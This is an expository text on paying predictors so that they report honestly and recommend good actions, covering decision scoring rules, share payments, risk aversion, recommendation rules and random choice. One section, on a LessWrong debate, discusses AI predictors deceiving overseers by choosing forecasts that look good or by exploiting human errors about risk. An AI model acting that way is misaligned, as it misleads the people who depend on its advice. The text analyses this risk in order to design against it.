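Any bonus, however small, can change the choice between projects that are close enough in value. But with three outcomes, honest Brier scores lie between 1/3 and 1, so a bonus of a tenth of the score can lower her expected utility by at most 6.7, and a bonus of a hundredth by at most 0.67. If she is content with a nearly optimal action, she can get the whole distribution this way. However, the predictor then has little reason to forecast carefully. With the smaller bonus, reporting 0.7 instead of 0.6 lowers its expected pay by only 0.0002.

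### What a single predictor can be paid to reveal

Oesterheld and Conitzer ask what a decision maker can learn from a predictor if she insists on getting exactly the best action. In their model, the predictor recommends an action and forecasts its outcome. She follows the recommendation and pays the predictor according to the forecast and the actual outcome, using what they call a *decision scoring rule*. The rule is proper if the predictor maximizes its expected payment by recommending the best action and forecasting its outcome honestly. They prove that a proper rule can give the predictor a strict incentive to name the best action and report that action's expected utility truthfully, but not to be truthful about anything else in the distribution, such as its variance or the chance of a particular outcome.

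The proof first shows that honest forecasts with equal means must have equal expected payments. If one action has a higher expected utility than another, an honest forecast of it must earn at least as much, or the predictor would recommend the worse action whenever the choice was between those two. Now compare the steady project with gambles that pay 100 or nothing. The steady project is better than a gamble with a 49 per cent chance of 100 and worse than one with a 51 per cent chance, so its expected payment must lie between theirs. The same holds at 49.9 and 50.1 per cent, and so on. Under a proper rule the expected payment is convex in the predictor's beliefs, so it cannot jump between these gambles. The steady project must therefore earn exactly as much as an even chance of 100 or nothing. By the same argument, so must every other distribution with a mean of 50. (The Brier rule fails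 this test, since it gives 1 for the steady project and 0.5 for the even gamble.)

Some lies don't reduce the predictor's expected payment. Suppose the predictor recommends the steady project but forecasts 0, 50 and 100 with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. This forecast is an equal mixture of the steady project and the even gamble. All three distributions have a mean of 50, so the predictor's expected payment for reporting any of them truthfully is the same amount, K. The mixture forecast therefore has an expected payment of K if the mixture is true. This is the average of its expected payments when the steady project is true and when the even gamble is true. Neither of those can be more than K, because the predictor would expect K from an honest report in either case. So both must be K, and the predictor loses nothing on average by reporting a spread that doesn't exist.

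The predictor can hide a spread just as easily. For the bold project, it could forecast a 1 per cent chance of nothing, a 78 per cent chance of 50 and a 21 per cent chance of 100. The true chance of nothing is 40 per cent, but the forecast has the correct mean of 60, so the predictor earns as much as it would for the true forecast.

The theorem does not cover forecasts that assign zero probability to a possible outcome. She could fine the predictor heavily if an outcome it ruled out occurs, since an honest predictor would never have to pay. But a dishonest one can avoid the fine by giving every outcome at least a tiny probability, as in the example. The limit also doesn't matter when there are only two outcomes, because the mean then determines the whole distribution.

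The theorem also does not imply that the predictor will lie. The false forecast earns no more than the true one, so an engineer who prefers to tell the truth when the pay is equal will report the full distribution. Oesterheld and Conitzer make a related point about predictors who use a second score only to break ties in the first. A Brier score could serve as the second score, which would give such a predictor a strict incentive to be accurate.

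If she maximises expected utility, she only needs to know the best action to make this decision. Knowing only the best action is a limitation when she wants the forecast for another purpose, such as deciding how much insurance to buy, or when her valuation depends on the shape of the distribution.

### The general form of the payment

Since only the mean matters, the predictor can simply report the expected utility of the recommended action. Let m be the reported mean and y the utility she obtains. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, apart from some extreme cases, the proper payments are exactly those of the form

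payment = f(m)(y − m) + F(m),

where F is a convex function and f(m) is its slope at m, which must never be negative.

For a given report, the payment is a straight line in y, which follows from the result about equal means. A predictor who reports 50 expects the same payment from the steady project and the even gamble, so the payment for an outcome of 50 must lie halfway between the payments for 0 and 100. Two outcomes that she values equally must also bring the same payment, even if they differ in other ways. The rest of the formula comes from a more general theorem in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012), which applies whenever the expected payment is linear in the predictor's beliefs.

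If the true mean is μ, a predictor who reports m expects F(m) + f(m)(μ − m). As with ordinary scoring rules, this is the height at μ of the tangent to F at m, which never lies above F, so the predictor maximizes its expected payment, at F(μ), by reporting μ. Since the slope is never negative, F(μ) does not fall as μ rises, and the predictor has no reason to recommend a worse action. It strictly prefers to recommend the best action if the slope is positive, and strictly prefers to report that action's mean truthfully if F is strictly convex. Paying a fixed share makes F a straight line, so the predictor strictly prefers to recommend the best action but not to report its mean truthfully.

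One simple choice is F(m) = m²/2, which has slope m. The payment is then

m(y − m) + m²/2 = y·m − m²/2.

An honest predictor expects a payment of 60²/2 = 1,800 for recommending the bold project and 50²/2 = 1,250 for recommending the steady one. The table shows the payments for several reports about the bold project.

| Reported expected utility | Payment if it succeeds | Payment if it fails | Expected payment |
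|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3,750 | −1,250 | 1,750 |
| 60 | 4,200 | −1,800 | 1,800 |
| 70 | 4,550 | −2,450 | 1,750 |
| 100 | 5,000 | −5,000 | 1,000 |

The expected loss from a false report is (μ − m)²/2, which grows with the square of the error, as under the Brier rule. But this payment does not reward predictability, as the Brier rule does. The predictor no longer gains by understating the bold project's value so that the steady one is chosen, because the most it can expect to be paid for the steady one is 1,250.

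The units are arbitrary. If each is worth a cent, the predictor expects $18 from the bold project but owes her $18 if it fails. A predictor who can't or won't pay her needs a fixed fee as well. The worst possible payment is −5,000 units, or −$50, for a report of 100 and an outcome of 0, so a fee of $50 would cover every case. The expected payments for honest reports would then be $68 and $62.50. The fee doesn't change the difference between them, but it makes the advice much more expensive.

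### Selling shares at rising prices

Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe these payments as a sale of shares in the decision maker's project. The predictor recommends a project and buys as many shares as it likes. Each share pays one unit for each unit of utility the decision maker obtains. In the example, the first share is almost free and the price rises by 1 with every share, so the sixtieth costs about 60.

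A predictor that recommends the bold project expects each share to pay 60, so it keeps buying until the price reaches 60. Its 60 shares cost 60²/2 = 1,800 and pay 3,600 on average, for an expected profit of 1,800. If it recommends the steady project, it buys 50 shares for 1,250, which pay 2,500, for a profit of 1,250. These are the same amounts as before. The decision maker can infer the expected utility from the number of shares bought, and the predictor wants her to succeed because it owns shares.

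The prices must be the same whichever project the predictor recommends. If shares in the steady project were cheaper, the predictor might recommend it for the discount. Prices must not fall as the predictor buys more. The predictor also must not be able to sell shares it doesn't own. If it could, it would profit from failure and might recommend the worst project.

She learns less with other price schedules. If she offers 100 shares at a fixed price of 55, the predictor will buy all of them for the bold project, and she learns only that the project's expected utility is at least 55. If no project is worth more than 50, the predictor buys nothing and has no reason to prefer that she take one project over another. She can prevent this indifference by giving the predictor one free share at the start.

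The predictor's profit depends on how good the best project is and not on how much the advice helped. A predictor who confirms her plan to take the steady project still earns 1,250.

### Judging outcomes or judging forecasts

Hudson objects that payment by shares requires the decision maker to specify her utility function, which is often difficult, and that the outcome may change that function or her ability to report it. Hudson adds that the predicted probabilities can be valuable in themselves, and the theorem shows that she can't reliably get them by paying in shares.

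Hudson and Oesterheld argued about this in the comments on *Conditional Prediction with Zero-Sum Training Solves Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post proposes asking two competing AI predictors for the outcome distribution of each action, then choosing the action whose distribution seems best. Hudson thought the main advantage was that people would not have to specify a utility function. Hudson argued that if people could write down the utility function they wanted, they could skip the predictions and train an AI to maximise it.

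Oesterheld replied that payment by shares requires less of the utility function than Hudson's proposal does. The decision maker has to judge only the outcome that occurred and pay in proportion to how good it was. Under Hudson's proposal, she has to compare whole distributions, which are enormous in realistic settings. If she maximises expected utility, this seems to mean putting a value on every possible outcome.

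Hudson still thought it much safer for a person to look at the forecasts and choose an action. Someone comparing distributions isn't optimizing hard for any one objective, whereas choosing by a fixed utility function makes it likely that bad outcomes will go unnoticed. This argument assumes that the AI reveals its information about each outcome, and getting it to do so is a separate unsolved problem.

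Oesterheld answered that she can read the forecasts before choosing under either method. She could ask for a distribution for every action, choose an action, calculate the expected utility of its forecast, and use that as the reported mean m in the payment formula. If the predictor knows nothing about her utilities, it has a strict incentive to be honest about every action, since any error might lead her to choose a worse one. But calculating m this way requires her to value every outcome in the forecast, so she loses the advantage of having to value only one.

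Oesterheld also worried that judging forecasts encourages deception. A predictor would search for actions whose outcome distributions look good in whatever format the person judging them sees, and it could exploit people's systematic errors about risk. Oesterheld expected people to judge single outcomes much better than whole distributions.

The earlier experiment on regret supports Oesterheld on this point, since people chose plainly worse lotteries in one format but not in another. But payment by shares has a similar weakness, because the predictor earns more from outcomes that look good to her when she pays, whether or not they are good. She can also reject a worrying forecast before she acts, but by the time she judges an outcome, it is too late to change it. Shares therefore suit decisions whose results she can measure soon and reliably, such as the profit from a plant. If the results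 may take decades to appear, or may impair her judgement, she has more reason to examine the forecasts first.

In a later paper, *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) accept that detailed predictions can quickly become too large to evaluate, and look for the simplest set of outcomes that would still lead to the right decision. Their example is a choice between keeping an old software system and installing a new one.

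| | Exceeds target | Meets target | Minor failure | Major failure | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 10 | 9 | 5 | 0 | |
| Old system | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 7.60 |
| New system | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 7.45 |

If the forecast combines the two kinds of success, and she treats them as equally likely, she still keeps the old system. If it also combines the two kinds of failure, the old system seems to be worth 7.40 and the new one 7.75, so she wrongly chooses the new one. Hudson and colleagues prove that no payment can always give a single predictor a strict reason to supply the simplest adequate set of outcomes. The crudest description is sometimes adequate, and the predictor must then earn the most for giving it. But the predictor could then give that description every time, and she would not know which details it left out. They show that two predictors can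 solve the problem if one earns a reward for adding detail that changes her decision.

### A predictor who dislikes risk

So far the predictor has cared only about its expected pay. Risk aversion is a particular problem when the predictor is paid in shares, because a share exposes it to the project's risk. Suppose its utility for a payment of z dollars is −e^(−θz), with θ = 0.01. This *exponential utility* describes someone whose caution doesn't depend on how much money they already have. The predictor then values an even chance of $100 or nothing the same as $38 for certain.

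If the predictor's share pays $1 per unit of utility, the steady project brings it $50 and the bold project brings it a gamble that it values at $47.70. It therefore recommends the steady project, although the decision maker would do better with the bold one. If the share pays only 10 cents per unit, the steady project brings the predictor $5 and the bold one a gamble that it values at $5.88, so it correctly recommends the bold project. The recommendation switches to the steady project when the share rises above about 81 cents per unit. A larger share leads the predictor to do more research, but it can also make the recommendation depend on the predictor's attitude to risk instead of the decision maker's.

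Ordinary scoring rules have a similar problem even when the forecast does not influence the decision. *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (2016) points out that a proper scoring rule typically does not produce accurate reports from a risk-averse forecaster. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an analyst who thinks a project has a 75 per cent chance of success. The analyst is paid 100[1 − (r − x)²] for reporting r, where x is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails.

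| Reported chance | Payment if it succeeds | Payment if it fails | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 93.75 | 43.75 | 81.25 |
| 0.50 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

A report of 0.5 pays less on average than an honest report but carries no risk, so a sufficiently cautious predictor prefers it. A less cautious predictor's best report lies between 0.5 and the honest one. The predictor with θ = 0.01 would report about 0.68. If the decision maker treats that as the predictor's actual belief and can get 70 from a safe alternative, she will turn down a project worth 75.

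Liu and Saona describe several kinds of repair. If she knows the predictor's utility function, she can choose the payments so that their utilities, and not the sums of money, follow a proper scoring rule. For exponential utility and two outcomes, they prove that the payments under which honesty is optimal are exactly those of the form

s(r, x) = −(1/θ) log[G(r) + g(r)(x − r)],

where G is a positive concave function and g(r) is its slope at r. The expression in square brackets is the height of the tangent at r, as in the construction of ordinary scoring rules. The function is concave instead of convex because this predictor maximises its expected utility by making the average of e^(−θs) as small as possible.

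The same idea fixes the problem with payment by shares. The decision maker could pay this predictor $100 for an outcome of 100, $38 for an outcome of 50 and nothing for an outcome of 0. The predictor values $38 as much as a 50 per cent chance of $100, so it values the steady project that much too. The bold project gives it a 60 per cent chance of $100, so it recommends the bold project, as she would want.

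Alternatively, she can leave the payments alone and correct the reports. If she knows that this predictor reports 0.68 when it believes 0.75, the distortion does no harm. This correction becomes unreliable when the predictor is very cautious. If θ were five times as large, the predictor would report 0.53 when it believed 0.6 and 0.58 when it believed 0.75, so a small error in the report would cause a large error in the corrected forecast.

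Both repairs require her to know how cautious the predictor is. Liu and Saona also work out which payments keep honesty optimal for every degree of risk aversion in their model. Apart from some freedom in how to treat reports of complete certainty, there are only two kinds: either the payment doesn't depend on the report, or the predictor gets a fixed larger sum if the outcome it called more likely occurs and a fixed smaller sum if not. She learns only which outcome is more likely from the second kind. That would be enough to choose between the steady and bold projects, which are equally good at even odds, but only if she could see how the bold project turned out whether or not she took it.

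Such a crude payment can still motivate research well. Suppose payments must lie between 0 and 1, and an analyst who starts at even odds can buy an assessment that will move the probability of success to either 75 or 25 per cent. If the crude payment gives 1 for naming the right outcome, the assessment raises the chance of being right from 0.5 to 0.75, so a risk-neutral analyst would spend up to 0.25 on it. Under the quadratic rule on the same scale, the expected payment rises only from 0.75 to 0.8125, so the same analyst would spend at most 0.0625. With the crude payment, moderate risk aversion can raise the most the analyst would spend to 0.263, but this maximum falls towards zero as risk aversion becomes extreme.

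She can get exact probabilities from a predictor of unknown caution by paying it in chances of winning a fixed prize. If the prize is $100 and the predictor would have scored 84 out of 100, it gets an 84 per cent chance of the $100. It can only win or not win, so it should maximise its chance of winning, however cautious it is. A method that the economist Edi Karni published in 2009 also works under risk aversion. It compares the reported probability with a random number. If the number is higher, the predictor gets a ticket that wins the prize with a probability equal to that number. Otherwise, it wins the prize if the event occurs. An honest report ensures that the predictor always gets the bet that is more likely to win by its own estimate.

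She can use prize chances to pay for a recommendation too. The payment y·m − m²/2 always lies between −5,000 and 5,000, so she can add 5,000 and divide by 10,000 to turn it into a probability of winning the prize. An honest predictor then has a 68 per cent chance of the prize if it recommends the bold project and 62.5 per cent if it recommends the steady one. The predictor has to understand how an uncertain project and a random draw combine into one overall chance, which can be hard. With a prize of $100, the better recommendation is worth only $5.50 more on average, so a predictor that finds the calculation confusing may not bother with it.

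## Paying a predictor when the shape of the distribution matters

A predictor that owns a share of the payoff will recommend the bold project, even if the decision maker prefers the steady one under the mean–variance or the risk-weighted valuation. A different share or a rising price for shares would not help, because under any decision scoring rule the predictor earns the most by recommending the project with the highest mean.

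She needs a payment that ranks the projects as she does, which Chen and colleagues call a *recommendation rule*. The predictor recommends an action and forecasts its outcome distribution q. She takes the action and pays S(q, x) if the outcome is x. S is a recommendation rule if, whatever the predictor believes, every recommendation that maximises its expected payment is one she would most prefer if she shared its beliefs. The predictor doesn't need to know her preferences, because the payment already reflects them.

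### When a recommendation rule exists

Chen and colleagues prove that for a decision maker with at least two actions, a recommendation rule exists if and only if her preferences have a subdifferentiable convex weak utility representation.

A *weak utility representation* is a function G of distributions such that G(p) is higher than G(q) whenever she strictly prefers p to q. Her own valuation is one such function, but not the only one. If her valuation is the square root of expected utility, it is not convex, but expected utility gives the same ranking and is convex, so a recommendation rule exists.

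G is *subdifferentiable* if, at every distribution, some flat surface touches its graph and never rises above it. A convex function always has such a surface, except perhaps at distributions that give some outcome zero probability, where the graph can become infinitely steep. Requiring the surface at those distributions too keeps the payments finite.

Such a function is enough because she can apply the construction for proper scoring rules to it. She pays the predictor the height, at the outcome that occurs, of the flat surface that touches G at the reported distribution. If an action has the distribution p, an honest forecast of it earns G(p) on average, and no other forecast of that action earns more. The predictor therefore recommends an action whose distribution has the highest G. She can't strictly prefer another action, because any action she strictly preferred would have a higher G.

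For the converse, suppose she has a recommendation rule S. Let V(p) be the most the predictor can expect to earn from an action with distribution p, across all the forecasts it could make. V is convex for the same reason that the expected score under a proper scoring rule is convex.

V must also respect her strict preferences. If it did not, she would strictly prefer some q to some p even though V(p) was at least V(q). A predictor might then believe that one action leads to p and every other action leads to q. It would expect to earn at least as much from recommending the first action as from recommending any other, and recommending a random choice would not earn more because V is convex. The predictor could therefore maximise its expected payment by recommending an action she likes less, so S would not be a recommendation rule.

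*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* derives the same convexity condition for other settings, including sales where a buyer reports how much an item is worth to them.

### Payments for the three valuations

The payment for a convex valuation is easy to find. Sarver (2018), in *Dynamic Mixture-Averse Preferences*, shows that a continuous convex valuation is the highest of a set of expected utilities, each with its own utility function. The decision maker can let the predictor pick a utility function from the set, then pay the predictor the utility which that function assigns to the outcome. The predictor picks the function that gives the recommended action its highest expected utility, and this equals the decision maker's own value for that action.

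For the mean–variance valuation, the predictor reports a mean m, and she pays

x − 0.01(x − m)².

If the true mean is μ, the expected payment is the mean–variance value minus 0.01(μ − m)², so the predictor does best to report μ.

For expected shortfall in the worst half, the predictor reports a threshold t, and she pays

t − 2 · max(t − x, 0).

Raising t by 1 adds 1 to the payment, but costs 2 whenever the outcome falls short of t. The predictor gains by raising t until the outcome would fall short half the time, so it reports the median.

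For the risk-weighted valuation with a squared risk function, the predictor reports R₅₀ and R₁₀₀, the chances of getting at least 50 and at least 100. Let I₅₀ be 1 if the payoff turns out to be at least 50 and 0 otherwise, and define I₁₀₀ in the same way. She pays

50(2R₅₀I₅₀ − R₅₀²) + 50(2R₁₀₀I₁₀₀ − R₁₀₀²).

If the true chance of reaching a level is P and the predictor reports R, the expression in brackets has expected value 2RP − R² = P² − (P − R)². An honest predictor reports R = P, so its expected payment is 50P₅₀² + 50P₁₀₀², which is the risk-weighted value.

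| Valuation | Honest report on the bold project | Payment if it succeeds | Payment if it fails | Expected payment, bold | Expected payment, steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean–variance | Mean of 60 | 84 | −36 | 36 | 50 |
| Expected shortfall | Median of 100 | 100 | −100 | 20 | 50 |
| Risk-weighted | Chances of 0.6 and 0.6 | 84 | −36 | 36 | 50 |

All three payments lead the predictor to recommend the steady project. She can scale them down to 1 per cent, as with shares, so that the predictor expects 0.50 from the steady project. The worst possible payment is then −1, so adding a fixed fee of 1 ensures that the predictor never owes her anything.

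Each payment also equals the payoff minus a penalty for forecasting badly. The mean–variance penalty is 0.01 times the squared error of the reported mean. The expected-shortfall payment equals x − |x − t|, so its penalty is the distance between the payoff x and the reported median t. The risk-weighted penalty is 50[(R₅₀ − I₅₀)² + (R₁₀₀ − I₁₀₀)²], a version of the ranked probability score that meteorologists use.

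Paying the predictor an accuracy score on top of a share makes it favour the more predictable project. An expected-utility maximiser doesn't want this, but a cautious decision maker does, and her valuation determines how strongly she wants the predictor to favour that project.

The expected-shortfall payment gives no weight to outcomes above the median, which few people would want. Sarver describes a less extreme version. For example, she could pay t plus half the excess when the payoff is above t, and t minus one and a half times the shortfall when it is below. An action is then worth three quarters of the average of the worst half of its outcomes plus a quarter of the average of the best half, so the bold project is worth 40.

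### Preferences that no recommendation rule can serve

The optimist with the square-root risk function has no recommendation rule. She values the steady project and the long shot, which pays 100 with probability 0.25, at 50 each, but she values a coin toss between them at 57.2. Suppose a third project has the same distribution as that coin toss.

Whatever forecast the predictor submits for the third project, the predictor could submit the same one for the steady project or the long shot. The expected payment for that forecast under the third project is the average of its expected payments under the other two, so at least one of those two projects pays the predictor at least as much. No payment can therefore give the predictor a strict reason to recommend the project she likes best. Real people who like mixtures for their own sake have the same problem.

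Disliking mixtures isn't always enough, though. Suppose a decision maker is disappointed when an outcome falls below an action's overall value. For her, that value is the action's mean outcome minus the average shortfall below the value itself, a special case of a theory that the economist Faruk Gul published in 1991. If the bold project is worth v, then v = 60 − 0.4v, so v is 42.9. The coin toss between the steady and bold projects is worth 45.8, which is between their separate values. She is cautious, prefers the steady project and never prefers a mixture to the better of its parts.

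But she has no recommendation rule either. Sarver's *Supplement to "Dynamic Mixture-Averse Preferences"* (2018) cites a proof by Simon Grant, Atsushi Kajii and Ben Polak that a preference that always ranks a mixture between its parts has a convex representation only if it is an expected-utility preference. She has to use a payment built for a similar convex valuation, which will sometimes produce the wrong recommendation.

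These difficulties arise only with three or more outcomes. If success and failure are the only outcomes and she always prefers a higher chance of success, a simple share of the payoff is a recommendation rule for her, no matter how her valuation depends on the probabilities.

### Committing to a valuation in advance

To specify the payment, she has to decide on her valuation before she hears the forecast. This can be difficult because people often give inconsistent answers when asked to value gambles.

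Suppose she agrees to a payment with a constant of 0.01 and later realises that 0.003 would have reflected her preferences better. With the smaller constant, the bold project is worth 60 − 0.003 × 2,400 = 52.8, so she should have taken it. The two projects tie at a constant of about 0.0042. She may never notice that she took the wrong project, because the predictor gives her a forecast only for the steady project, which it recommends.

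If she can overrule the recommendation after reading the forecast, the predictor will choose its forecast partly to influence whether she does, and the theorem will no longer guarantee good advice.

A recommendation rule also reproduces any flaws in the valuation. The mean–variance decision maker values an even chance of 300 or nothing at 150 − 0.01 × 22,500 = −75, so she would prefer a guaranteed payoff of 0. Her valuation can go wrong even when payoffs are 100 or less. She values a 20 per cent chance of 50 at 6 and a 20 per cent chance of 100 at only 4. If those were her two options, the predictor would maximise its payment by recommending the chance of 50, although the chance of 100 is clearly better.

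The payment can fall when the outcome improves. Suppose she takes the steady project because the engineer forecast a mean payoff of 50, and a buyer then offers the engineer 300 for its output. If the engineer accepts on her behalf, the payment falls from 50 to 300 − 0.01 × 250² = −325, so the engineer would do better to turn the buyer away. In general, the payment starts to fall once the payoff is more than 50 above the reported mean.

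Sarver proves that this problem and the strange rankings have the same cause. A convex valuation respects dominance, meaning it never ranks a dominated distribution above the one that dominates it, exactly when some set of nondecreasing utility functions represents the valuation. If her valuation respects dominance, she can choose payments that never reward the predictor for making the outcome worse. The payments for expected shortfall and the risk-weighted valuation already have this property. But the expected-shortfall payment is flat above the median, so it gives the predictor no reason to help the project do better than that.

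The mean–variance decision maker can correct her payment rule in two ways. One is to multiply the variance by a smaller constant. If payoffs always lie between 0 and 100, a constant of 0.005 or less ensures that the payment never falls as the payoff rises. At 0.005 she still prefers the steady project, which scores 50 against 48 for the other.

Alternatively, she can keep the constant at 0.01 and hold the payment at m + 25 once the payoff is more than 50 above m. This changes her valuation only where large gains used to lower an action's value. The bold project is still worth 36, but a 20 per cent chance of 100 is now worth 6.25, more than a 20 per cent chance of 50. The even chance of 300 rises in value from −75 to 25. With the cap, the predictor's best report is no longer always the mean, because a lower figure sometimes gives it a higher expected payment.

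### Getting the whole distribution

Shape-dependence also has an advantage, since it lets some decision makers elicit an honest report of the entire distribution. An expected-utility maximiser who insists on the best action can give the predictor a strict incentive to be honest only about that action's mean. Chen and colleagues show that if a decision maker's preferences have a subdifferentiable and *strictly* convex weak utility representation, some recommendation rule gives the predictor a strict incentive to forecast the recommended action's distribution honestly.

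The risk-weighted valuation in the example is strictly convex. Under the payment for shares, the predictor could hide most of the bold project's 40 per cent chance of failure without lowering its own expected payment, by forecasting outcomes of 0, 50 and 100 with probabilities of 0.01, 0.78 and 0.21. Under the risk-weighted payment, the same false forecast lowers the expected payment for the bold project from 36 to 20.8.

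The earlier impossibility proof relied on a property of expected utility: a mixture of two equally good distributions is as good as either one. Under the risk-weighted valuation, the mixture is worse than either, so the payment can penalise a predictor who reports the mixture when one of the two distributions is true. For the steady project, forecasting an equal mixture of a certain 50 and a 71 per cent chance of 100 lowers the predictor's expected payment from 50 to 42.7.

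The incentive is also fairly strong. At a 1 per cent scale, a predictor that reports a 70 per cent chance of success instead of 60 loses 0.01. This is fifty times what it would lose under the smaller accuracy bonus that an expected-utility maximiser could add to a share. The decision maker also does not have to accept a worse recommendation.

Some shape-dependent valuations don't allow this. The mean–variance payment rewards an honest mean, but the predictor can report any spread. If there are only three possible payoffs, she can elicit the whole distribution by basing the payment on e^(MV/100), which gives the same ranking and is strictly convex. With more payoffs, many distributions share the same mean and variance. She is indifferent among them and all their mixtures, so the predictor can report one in place of another without reducing the expected payment. Expected shortfall in the worst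 half similarly gives the predictor no reason to be honest about how outcomes are distributed above the median.

Chen and colleagues leave open which preferences have a strictly convex representation and whether any others allow a full and honest forecast.

### A further choice behind the valuation

Under these rules, the predictor chooses a number, such as m or t, before the outcome is known. Sometimes the decision maker has to make a similar choice herself.

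Suppose that each project's payoff is a number of units of output, and that the company must sell its output before it knows how much it will have. It promises t units at a price of 1 each. If it produces too little, it has to buy the missing units at 2 each, and it can't sell any surplus. With an output of x, its profit is

t − 2 · max(t − x, 0),

which is the payment for expected shortfall. With the steady project, the company promises 50 units and earns 50. With the bold project, it does best to promise 100, and its profit is 100 if the project succeeds and −100 if it fails, or 20 on average. A company that simply maximises expected profit will therefore rank the projects by the expected shortfall of their output.

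*Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences* (Machina, 1984) studied preferences that arise in this way. *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty* (Ergin and Sarver, 2015) gives the example of a student who must choose a house near one of two schools, possibly before she knows which school she will attend. An observer who sees her preferences over school assignments but not her choice of house might conclude that she violates independence. If the outcomes include the house as well as the school, she maximises expected utility.

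The same mathematics applies to every convex valuation, since each is the maximum of a set of expected utilities. Conversely, any decision problem produces a proper scoring rule. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) describe someone who uses a forecast to choose the decision with the highest expected utility. Her resulting utility is a proper score for the forecast, because her expected utility is highest when the forecast is correct. Chen and Waggoner use the same idea, with a scoring rule that makes the best decision for the reported belief.

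This can justify using expected utility if she actually has a further choice to make. The company's preference for the steady project then shows only that "units of output" was an incomplete description of the outcome. The company can include the advance sale in the action, ask the predictor to recommend a project and a number of units to promise, and pay the predictor a share of the final profit. The results on paying for expected utility then apply.

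She can test this explanation by imagining that the news will arrive early. If the company learned its output before making any promises, it would sell everything it had and earn 60 on average from the bold project, so it should switch to that project. If she would still choose the steady project when no plans depended on the outcome, the further choice doesn't explain her preference. According to Ergin and Sarver, people with a hidden choice typically want early news. Someone hoping for a promotion, for example, would like to know the result before deciding how much to save.

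The hidden choice may be impossible to observe. For example, Sarver suggests that people may prepare themselves mentally for what might happen, which is easier when they know what is coming. But because the formula fits every convex valuation, its fit is not evidence that anyone makes such a choice. If she can't say what she would do differently after hearing the news early, calling her an expected-utility maximiser adds little.

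If a coin toss makes planning harder, a person who must plan before learning the outcome can only be worse off on average. The need to plan early therefore can't explain why the optimist likes coin tosses, or why the disappointed decision maker ranks them as she does.

### Choosing at random

A decision maker who has no recommendation rule, or hasn't settled on a valuation, can still get honest forecasts if she is willing to take every action with positive probability. She asks for a full forecast of each action's outcome, then decides how likely she is to take each action. She draws an action at random with those probabilities and pays the predictor a strictly proper score for its forecast of that action's outcome, divided by the probability of drawing that action.

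Suppose she prefers the steady project and takes it with probability 0.99, leaving 0.01 for the bold one. With a Brier score in dollars, an honest predictor gets 1/0.99, or about $1.01, if she draws the steady project. If she draws the bold one, it gets $68 for a success and $28 for a failure. Its expected payment is

0.99 × (1/0.99) + 0.01 × (0.52/0.01) = 1 + 0.52 = $1.52.

The probabilities cancel, so the predictor's expected payment is $1.52 whichever project she favours. The predictor can no longer gain by steering her towards the predictable one. If it reported a 40 per cent chance of success for the bold project instead of 60, its expected payment would fall to $1.44.

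Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions that the assistant is less likely to mark. But if the assistant might mark any question, and divides the score on the marked question by the chance of marking it, students have a reason to work equally hard on all of them.

They also prove that guaranteeing full honesty requires some randomness. If she will never take a certain action, two predictors who disagree only about that action expect the same payment from every report. The same reports are therefore best for both, so they can't both have a strict incentive to report their own beliefs. With a single predictor, she can give an action no chance of being chosen after certain exceptional forecasts, but arbitrarily close to each of these is another forecast after which she must give it some chance.

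The method works for any valuation, including the optimist's and the disappointed decision maker's. It also removes the need to commit to a valuation in advance. She can read all the forecasts, think about what she wants and then choose any probabilities she likes, as long as they are all above zero and the predictor knew they would be.

The main drawback is that she will sometimes take an action she doesn't want. The table shows this for a decision maker who prefers the steady project.

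| Probability of the bold project | Loss, mean–variance | Loss, expected shortfall | Loss, risk-weighted | Payment if she draws the bold project and it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.49 | 4.00 | 3.74 | $6.80 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.40 | $68 |
| 0.1% | 0.015 | 0.04 | 0.04 | $680 |

Making the unwanted project less likely reduces her loss but raises the largest payment in proportion. Chen, Kash and colleagues show in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that this payment has no upper limit if the probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. They find the smallest probability her budget allows by dividing the largest unscaled payment by the budget. If the largest unscaled payment is $1 and her budget is $50, each project needs a probability of at least 2 per cent. With eleven possible projects, she would then have at least a 20 per cent chance of taking one of the ten she likes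 less.

Even a small probability of taking an action matters if the action would be disastrous. If one project would bankrupt the company, with a utility of −10,000, a 1 per cent chance of taking it lowers expected utility by about 100, which is more than the utility of either the steady or the bold project.

The large, unlikely payments are also a problem if the predictor is risk-averse. Suppose the predictor with exponential utility and θ = 0.01 advises a decision maker who maximises expected utility and chooses her preferred project with probability 0.99. If the predictor reports honestly, she prefers the bold project, and the predictor values its own uncertain payment at $1.16. If it reports a 49 per cent chance of success, she prefers the steady project, and the predictor values its payment at $1.40. Risk aversion therefore gives the predictor a reason to steer her choice, which the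 scaling was meant to prevent.

The mean–variance decision maker also has to carry out whichever project she draws. If she draws the bold project, she has to accept a project worth 36 to her when one worth 50 is still available. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* gives the example of a manager who must risk hiring the slower of two developers, and concludes that nobody would believe the manager's promise to do so. If the predictor expects her to draw again until she gets the project she wants, its forecasts for the other projects no longer affect its payment, and it can mislead her as before. She could hand the draw to a third party with the power to enforce the result.

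She may be able to avoid the draw if she can check every forecast another way. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists proxy outcomes and outcomes observed before the decision among the alternatives to random choice. For example, the company could run a small pilot of each project, pay the predictor for its forecasts of the pilots, and then choose the project it prefers. This gives the predictor a reason to be honest about the pilots. How much she learns about the full projects depends on how closely the pilots resemble them.

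## Asking for less than the full distribution

If payoffs can be any whole number from 0 to 100, a full forecast of one project contains 101 probabilities, and a choice among ten projects needs more than a thousand. The decision maker may prefer to ask for a summary of each distribution, such as its mean, or for a shorter list of outcomes. But for some summaries, she can't get an honest answer. The reason is easiest to see when the forecast doesn't affect what she does, so suppose for now that she has already committed to the bold project.

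### Saying which number she wants

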